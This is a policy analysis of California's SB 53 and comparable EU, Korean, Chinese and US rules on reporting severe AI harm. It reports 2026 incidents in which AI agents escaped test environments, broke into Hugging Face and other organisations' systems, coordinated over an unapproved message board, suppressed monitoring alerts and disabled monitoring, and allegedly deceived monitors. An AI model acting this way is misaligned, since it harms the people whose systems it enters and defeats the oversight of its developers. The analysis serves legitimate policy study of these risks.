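The theft of a model can be a warning of worse harm, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made developers disclose it before anybody was hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. The final text requires disclosure only if the theft leads to an injury, but that injury might happen a year later in another country, and the developer might never connect it to the theft.

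The 2026 incidents in which models escaped on their own raised the same difficulty. The table compares the main cases with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Incident | Outcome | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government portal, June | A developer's agents entered the portal | Not for the entry alone |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents entered the company's servers | State officials say no; the rule on deception leaves some doubt |
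| Three outside organisations, disclosed in July | Anthropic's Claude models got into their systems | Probably not |
| Meta's breakout, disclosed soon afterwards | A similar escape from testing | Probably not |
| US government websites, disclosed in September | OpenAI's agents dealt in unexpected ways with sites of two agencies | Probably not |
| Agents working inside OpenAI, disclosed in October | Agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Possibly |

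Nobody has reported a death, an injury or a loss near a billion dollars from any of these events. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. Those three therefore do not apply. Shortly after the Hugging Face attack, it was unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data, KQED reported. Even if they had, the legal position would have been the same unless the loss was enormous.

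Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. OpenAI had announced its role on July 21, so if the attack had been reportable, the 15-day reporting period would have ended by August 5. LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable.

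It is unclear whether the incident falls under the rule on models that deceive their developer, which requires increased catastrophic risk and exempts tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' skill at hacking, not their honesty, so the exemption probably does not apply. Whether the agents deceived anyone is less certain. Breaking out of a closed environment through a software flaw is not in itself a deception. But about 1,200 agents found a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and 700 of them joined the attack. Agents that hid messages or gave their monitors false accounts of their work would fit the rule much better.

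OpenAI's own description of the attack makes it easier to argue that the risk increased. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Snow's answer was reasonable given what officials knew in August, but it should not be treated as final.

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, makes that answer harder to defend. According to the Associated Press, the complaint describes models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If Bonta can prove that this happened outside a test of deception and raised the chance of a catastrophe, OpenAI had a reportable incident. The Los Angeles Times' account of the complaint mentions no claim under SB 53.

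OpenAI's October disclosure is the best candidate for a reportable incident. The company found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work to hide something from their developer, the incident would be reportable if it also showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI learned of the ability only by testing for it, the exception would apply.

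Some experts object to calling the Hugging Face attack a loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that the models were pursuing a task that people had set them and given them access to do, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She has a point about the cause, since OpenAI had asked for the highest possible score on a hacking test. But OpenAI had not asked the agents to attack another company, and the attack happened outside its control. The dispute would have mattered legally if someone had been hurt.

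No report to California about any of these incidents is publicly known. One could exist, because the reports are confidential and a company may report more than the act requires. The first official sign of one may come in the state's summary for 2027.

### The clause on "other grave harms"

SB 1047's definition of critical harm included a catch-all for harms its drafters had not thought of. After weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, the definition ended with "other grave harms to public safety and security that are of comparable severity". A version of this clause was in the bill from the early prints to the text Newsom vetoed.

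Critics objected that the clause was vague. Suppose a model acting alone published the medical records of ten million Californians. Nobody would die, and the records have little clear value as property. Lawyers might disagree about whether this was as grave as $500 million of damage or only a very large breach of privacy. A developer would have had to guess which view a court would take, and a wrong guess could have meant releasing a model that SB 1047 prohibited.

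Defenders of the clause could answer that courts routinely interpret general words at the end of a list, and usually limit them to things similar to those on the list. The words "public safety and security" also narrowed the clause, so it would have left out biased hiring, most deepfakes and the concentration of wealth in two companies. It would more plausibly have covered a model that shut down a state's emergency phone lines for two days, even if nobody could prove that any death resulted. These limits answer much of the objection, but borderline cases would still have been hard to decide, particularly since SB 1047 measured severity partly by the undefined phrase "mass casualties".

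SB 53 has no equivalent clause. If a harm falls outside both figures or outside the listed conduct, developers can ignore it until the Legislature amends the act. The omission is harder to defend in SB 53 than it would have been in SB 1047, because vagueness burdens a company much less when the law requires disclosure than when it prohibits a release. A developer unsure whether the phone-line attack counted could include it in its framework. The clause would work less well as a trigger for incident reports, where a company faces a penalty for guessing wrong. Legislators could therefore restore it for planning and leave it out of the reporting rules.

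The clause alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, because breaking into one company's servers is not comparable to mass casualties. A different part of SB 1047 probably would have. The California Legislature's text of the bill required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. An escape from a closed test environment is clearly a failed control, and OpenAI's public statements would have supported the finding of increased risk.

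### Was the scope narrow on purpose?

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that they never meant it to cover every serious harm. The act's findings refer to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not to discrimination, deepfakes or elections. A law limited to a few very large dangers is easier to pass and enforce, and it is unfair to criticise a law on catastrophes for leaving out employment discrimination.

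The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the law, complained that it made developers spend time on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The law does omit demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots. But that is an argument for adding laws on those harms, since a company can prepare for a biological attack and fix its chatbot at the same time.

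The reply fails for the agent incidents. The act's findings list loss of control and hacking as dangers, and they call timely reporting essential to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The drafters also foresaw incidents before a model's release, since a report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to AGORA's copy of the act. The July 2025 draft's broader rule on loss of control might even have covered the Hugging Face breach, because repairing a breached system costs money.

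Wiener now says it was a mistake not to cover the hack, according to Pho. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reports. Ziosi describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. Escapes that hurt nobody are some of the best evidence available because officials can learn from them before anyone dies.

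### Which harms do other laws cover?

A second defence of SB 53 is that other laws already cover many of the harms it omits. California Attorney General Bonta told The San Francisco Standard in 2025 that "all antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply". His office had issued two legal advisories that year on how existing law applies to companies that develop, sell or use AI. Bonta also joined 44 other attorneys general in warning 12 companies about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*.

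The Governor of California claims that the state has laws on "nearly every major area of AI policy", including children's chatbots, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, cybersecurity and workers. The list does not include elections or concentrated power. The table compares the cases above with some of the laws that apply.

| Harm | Main protection | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Victims can sue people who make or knowingly distribute them, for up to $250,000 if they acted with malice | Victims have to find out who made the picture |
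| Biased hiring | Civil rights rules in force since October 2025 cover automated screening | Rejected applicants rarely learn why |
| Surveillance | Privacy law gives Californians rights over data that larger companies hold | It does not bind foreign governments |
| Election deepfakes | A federal judge struck down two of the main state laws in August 2025 | Most deceptive videos |
| Concentrated power | Antitrust law | Size and wealth gained lawfully |
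| Suicides linked to chatbots | SB 243 of 2025 requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against self-harm, and lets injured users sue | Some general chatbots may fall outside the definition |
| Petty fraud | Theft and consumer protection law | Scammers abroad, and losses too small to pursue |
| Agents that enter outside systems | Public nuisance and unfair competition law | Prompt notice to the state |

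Existing law works best when a victim knows about the harm and can identify a defendant, as the family of a teenager who died usually can. It may help such a family more than a broader SB 53 would, because SB 53 does not let victims sue. Existing law is weakest on elections, where courts struck down much of what the Legislature passed, and on concentrated power, since antitrust law doesn't stop a company from becoming powerful by selling a better product.

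Bonta's case against OpenAI tests whether existing law can address escaped agents. He alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and he asks the court to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. Those remedies are much stronger than the million-dollar penalty in SB 53, and neither claim requires fifty victims or a billion dollars in damage. California's computer crime law would be harder to use, because it punishes people who knowingly break into a system. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

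The lawsuit also shows what information the state lacks without a duty to report. Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. His office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, some involving government databases of sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it published detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and has cooperated with the Attorney General's office.

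A report under SB 53 would have given officials less than those subpoenas demanded. It only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. But it would have arrived within 15 days and given the state a list of incidents to investigate, so officials would not have had to guess what to ask. Another law might occasionally reveal some of these incidents, because it requires a company that loses the personal data of more than 500 Californians to notify the Attorney General. But the company that must notify is the one whose systems the agents entered, and it may not know that an AI developer was responsible.

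### Would more reports hide the worst ones?

If developers had to disclose every harm, officials might miss the few reports that mattered most. This is a strong objection in the case of chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to 1.2 million people a week, and no emergency office could read a report on each. A yearly total would be more useful. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Yearly totals would also work better than individual reports for deepfakes and small frauds.

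The same reply is weak for escaped agents. If each of five large developers had 80 incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small team could read. The number would grow as companies run more agents, and a rule that covered every program that failed to follow an instruction would produce thousands of trivial reports. The state would therefore need a test that separates break-ins from failed instructions. A reasonable test would be whether the agent entered somebody else's system without permission. That test would have covered the incidents at Hugging Face, the Australian portal and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered, and officials could apply it on the first day, before anyone knows what the damage will cost.

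## How do other jurisdictions define severe AI harm?

Most governments that have tried to define severe AI harm have described it in words rather than numbers. The European Union, South Korea and the countries that met in Seoul in 2024 set no minimum number of victims or minimum loss, although a single death is enough to trigger an incident report in the EU. China sets numerical thresholds for cybersecurity incidents, and they are much lower than California's. In the United States, some federal bills have included numerical thresholds and others have not.

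### The European Union's two definitions

The EU's AI Act uses separate definitions for what a developer must assess in advance and what it must report afterwards. The first is "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models that has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies that build products on the model. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, in the explanatory preamble, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples.

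The EU uses a computing threshold to decide which models are covered. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, but a developer can contest the presumption.

Article 3 also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, whereas SB 53 addresses probability only through the word "material". A European developer therefore has to weigh a huge but unlikely disaster against a smaller but likely one, although the EU act gives no scale for doing so.

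The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must analyse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. To look for other systemic risks, signatories must also draw on a longer list of examples, including discrimination, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images, none of which SB 53 covers. A company may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of these kinds, but only after considering them.

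To judge whether a risk is systemic, signatories consider how fast it could materialise, whether it could trigger other risks, how hard the damage would be to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm. Each company then defines its own "systemic risk tiers", justifies them and decides which risks are acceptable. Unlike California, the EU lets companies set the harm threshold as well as their capability thresholds, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office.

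The reporting definition is more concrete. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to the death of a person, serious harm to somebody's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the code, the time a developer has to report runs from when it learns of its model's involvement and depends on the harm:

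- two days for the disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must update its first report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and its final report must analyze the cause, whereas SB 53 requires only a short description. The code also lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report, so nobody has to decide whether a series of thefts was one event or thousands.

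DLA Piper (2025) noted that the act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and that industry had complained of confusion. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open, which gives developers some leeway.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face illustrates the problem. The code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that a signatory must report within five days. But Article 3 of the act does not mention breaches, and the code gives the act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. OpenAI could argue that a break-in is a serious incident only if it also caused one of the harms in the act, such as serious harm to property. That argument is weak, because it would make the five-day deadline almost pointless. OpenAI could also argue that the act's definition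 of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. This argument is stronger, though the code covers a model's whole life, including development.

### South Korea and the Seoul commitments

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending. The definition depends more on the field of use than on the scale of harm, so a program that screens loan applications can qualify even if it poses no risk of mass casualties.

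Developers of the largest models have separate duties to identify, assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. The government set the computing threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and added conditions about how advanced and how risky the model is. The law does not define a safety incident by a number of victims. Fines reach only 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, so developers risk little money if they misread the vague definition. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

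Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds at which "severe risks" from a model would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments don't define "severe". Companies can base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

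The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave two examples of severe risk: a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could evade human oversight. Both resemble conduct listed in SB 53, but without its casualty and dollar thresholds. Their absence is unsurprising in a promise that companies make to governments, since nobody can fine a company for breaking it. SB 53 turned a similar promise into law, so its drafters needed a boundary that a court could enforce.

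### China counts people, hours and yuan

China's most detailed definitions of severe digital harm are in its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 1, 2025 (Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025)). The rules apply to organisations that run networks in China, whether or not AI is involved. Incidents include software defects and equipment failures as well as attacks (Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025)).

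The rules sort incidents into four grades. *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Yang, 2025) lists more than a dozen criteria for the upper three, and the table gives four of the main ones. An incident that meets any one criterion for a grade qualifies for it, and the lowest grade covers incidents that meet none of the criteria.

| Grade | Critical infrastructure fails for | People whose transport, utilities or similar services suffer | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss |
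|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 6 hours | More than 10 million | 100 million or more | More than 100 million yuan ($14 million) |
| Major | More than 1 hour | More than 1 million | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) |
| Significant | More than 10 minutes | More than 100,000 | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan ($700,000) |

California's damage threshold is about 70 times the loss that puts an incident in China's top grade. In China, operators of critical infrastructure must report within an hour, certain state bodies within two hours and everyone else within four. An operator that does not know the cause or full effect by then reports what it knows and adds the rest later. SB 53 has no similar procedure for updating a loss estimate that grows after the deadline.

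None of the criteria Yang lists is a number of deaths, although China's work-safety rules grade accidents partly by death toll. One criterion concerns government control of information. An incident reaches the top grade if hackers put illegal or harmful content on a central news website and social media users repost it 100,000 times. The authorities can therefore give an embarrassing message the same grade as a power cut that affects ten million people. A definition with precise numbers can still be biased, because the government chooses what to count.

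According to Global Times, a draft put an incident in the top grade if it affected the work and lives of more than 30 percent of a province's population. The final rules raised the threshold to 50 percent.

China describes severe AI harm in words rather than numerical thresholds. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document published in September 2025 by two bodies under the country's internet regulator, warns of loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations" (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into Chinese policy.

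The framework grades risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on a system's setting, intelligence and scale of use, not on a count of victims (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Ten days after publication, the standards committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grades. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules faster than the United States would. A future standard could contain figures, as the cybersecurity rules do.

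### Federal bills in the United States

Congress has considered proposals with California's figures, proposals with none, and proposals that would simply stop states from enforcing their own laws.

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill both use California's figures. If either became law, the numbers Senator Wiener's staff had to pick would apply nationwide.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, sets no casualty or dollar threshold for harm. It uses the broad term "adverse AI incident", which includes a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure and a significant erosion of civil liberties or of healthy labour markets. The bill would ban developers of the largest models from deploying them before submitting them to a Department of Energy testing programme,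 with fines of at least a million dollars a day. The requirement depends on the computing power used in training, so a developer would not need to estimate the size of any harm to know whether it had to take part.

Other proposals would have overridden state laws without defining severe harm. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. If Congress overrode state laws without its own definition, the country would have no severity threshold. If it adopted California's figures, they would become harder to change because only Congress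 could amend them.

None of these proposals had become law by late 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on January 3, 2027, will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

### Three days without hospitals

Suppose a frontier model manages the computer network that links 20 hospitals. The network fails, and the hospitals turn patients away for three days. Four patients die because ambulances have to drive farther. The hospitals and their suppliers lose $300 million, and nobody else is seriously hurt.

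The outage falls far short of both California thresholds. Four people died, while the casualty threshold is 51, and the loss is less than a third of the damage threshold even if all of it counts as property loss. The developer might still have to report the outage, depending on how it happened.

| Cause of the outage | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model installs a faulty update | Report within 10 days, because of the deaths | Probably no report | Top grade |
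| The model ignores commands to stop and locks out the staff | Report within 10 days, or 5 if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 15 days, as a loss of control that caused death | Top grade |
| Criminals tell a model to attack the network, and it does so alone | Report within 5 days | Probably no report | Top grade |

The EU's two-day deadline for infrastructure probably doesn't apply, because hospitals that reopen after three days have not suffered an "irreversible" disruption. It might apply if the outage had permanently destroyed patients' records. A long closure with no lasting damage could therefore be less urgent under the code than a short one that destroyed records, which seems a poor way to rank emergencies.

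In China, the outage's $300 million loss, about 2.1 billion yuan, would put it in the top grade even if only a twentieth of the loss were direct. If the network counts as critical infrastructure, three days is also 12 times the six-hour limit. Even with almost no losses, the outage could be reportable, because the rules count disruption to medical care that affects the daily lives of more than 100,000 people, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*. But the network's operator has the duty to report, so the Chinese authorities would hear about the outage within hours, possibly without learning that an AI model had caused it.

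It would be hardest to prove that the delay caused the deaths. Patients who arrive late at a distant hospital may already be very ill, and doctors often cannot say whether arriving twenty minutes earlier would have saved them. Under the EU code, a developer has to report if it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". In California, a developer that attributed all four deaths to the patients' illnesses could argue that it had nothing to report. In China, the outcome would be the same even if no one had died.

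Before the outage, the jurisdictions' requirements differ less than the table suggests. A signatory to the EU code has to analyse loss of control and cyberattacks whatever the likely death toll, though its own risk tiers determine whether it would accept the risk of an outage like this one. A California developer can leave this scenario out of its framework, but it would still have to plan for a model that could close 2,000 hospitals, and the safeguards would probably be much the same.

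### Numbers against words

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that a company should be able to tell what the law requires before the state punishes it. American courts can strike down a penalty if the law is too vague to give fair notice, although they tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. Companies have more reason to ask how much damage is "serious" in the EU, where the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is greater. A company with 10 billion dollars of revenue could face a fine of up to 300 million dollars, compared with a maximum of one million per violation in California.

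But the figures in the state laws are less predictable than they look, because the laws don't define a serious injury, a loss of property or a single incident. The clearest test in any of these laws is the EU's "death of a person", which needs no rules for adding up victims because one death is enough. How low a threshold is therefore matters more for predictability than whether it is written in numbers or words.

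Verbal definitions cover a broader range of harms than numerical thresholds. Their defenders can argue that severity has several dimensions, and that casualties and dollars measure only two of them. For example, two attacks might each cost 300 million dollars, but one might be over in a week while the other permanently exposes the medical histories of a whole country. The features listed in the EU code, such as speed and irreversibility, distinguish the two attacks, but California's figures do not. Numbers can also cover a broad range of harms if a government uses enough of them. China's rules count hours without service, leaked records, and people without water or transport, none of which SB 53 counts. They still omit harms that their drafters did not think to measure, including deaths.

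Harm is easiest to prove when a log already records it. A hospital can tell within minutes how long its network has been down, but establishing a billion dollars of damage may take a year of accounting. "Serious" is easy to apply to extreme cases but very hard to apply to intermediate ones. One national authority might consider a loss of 50,000 euros serious harm to property, while another might require five million.

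If the law sets a single high figure, a company that wants to avoid reporting can look for an estimate just below it. If the law defines serious harm in words, no estimate guarantees safety, but the company can decide in private that the harm was not serious and wait for somebody to disagree. China's many alternative criteria leave the least room for avoidance. To hide the hospital outage, the operator would have to understate the loss, the length of the failure and the number of people affected, because any one of the three could trigger the duty to report. A regulator could check the length of the failure against the hospitals' records.

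For anyone who distrusts the regulator, the strongest objection to defining severe harm in words is that it gives officials discretion. An official can treat the same event as serious if an unpopular company caused it and minor if a national champion did. Guidance and court decisions reduce that danger over several years, and the EU expects both. Numerical thresholds reduce it immediately, which matters in American states where the attorney general is an elected politician. But China's rules combine precise figures with wide discretion, because each of the upper grades ends with a clause covering other serious threats.

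For reporting past incidents, a list of varied criteria with low thresholds seems the best of these models, because officials get the information quickly and no one has to argue over what an adjective means. For planning, the EU's qualitative wording works better, because a developer cannot predict the death toll of a hypothetical disaster. The case for a single high threshold is strongest when the legal consequence is severe, as in Anthropic's draft bill, under which a judge could take a product off the market.

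### Would a mixed definition solve the problem?

A legislature could keep the figures and add a clause for harms of similar gravity, as SB 1047 did with "comparable severity". This would help with harms of an unusual kind, but it would do little for the hospital outage, because a court would measure "comparable" against the figures next to it, and four deaths and 300 million dollars are not comparable to fifty deaths or a billion dollars. China's clause for other threats is broader mainly because the figures beside it are low.

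The EU's treatment of computing power suggests a better way to combine a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgment. The law uses 10^25 operations as a presumption, which is enough to settle most cases, and either side can contest the rest. The chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter have urged the Commission to let developers contest the presumption more quickly, because they expect hundreds of models to pass the threshold within a few years. They had assumed that the heaviest duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

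A severity threshold could work the same way. The law would define a catastrophic risk in words and presume that any harm to more than fifty people, or costing more than a billion dollars, qualifies. Below those figures, the state would have to show that the harm was as grave for some other reason, such as the number of people who lost medical care. Developers would know that any harm above either figure counts, and officials could still act on a disaster the drafters had not imagined.

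That design would need an agency with the power to interpret its terms, or companies would wait years for courts to do it. New York's Department of Financial Services could publish examples and update them as incidents occur. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such power, so a presumption there would leave the Attorney General to develop the definition one lawsuit at a time. A few low reporting thresholds, such as hours without an essential service, would be easier for California to administer.
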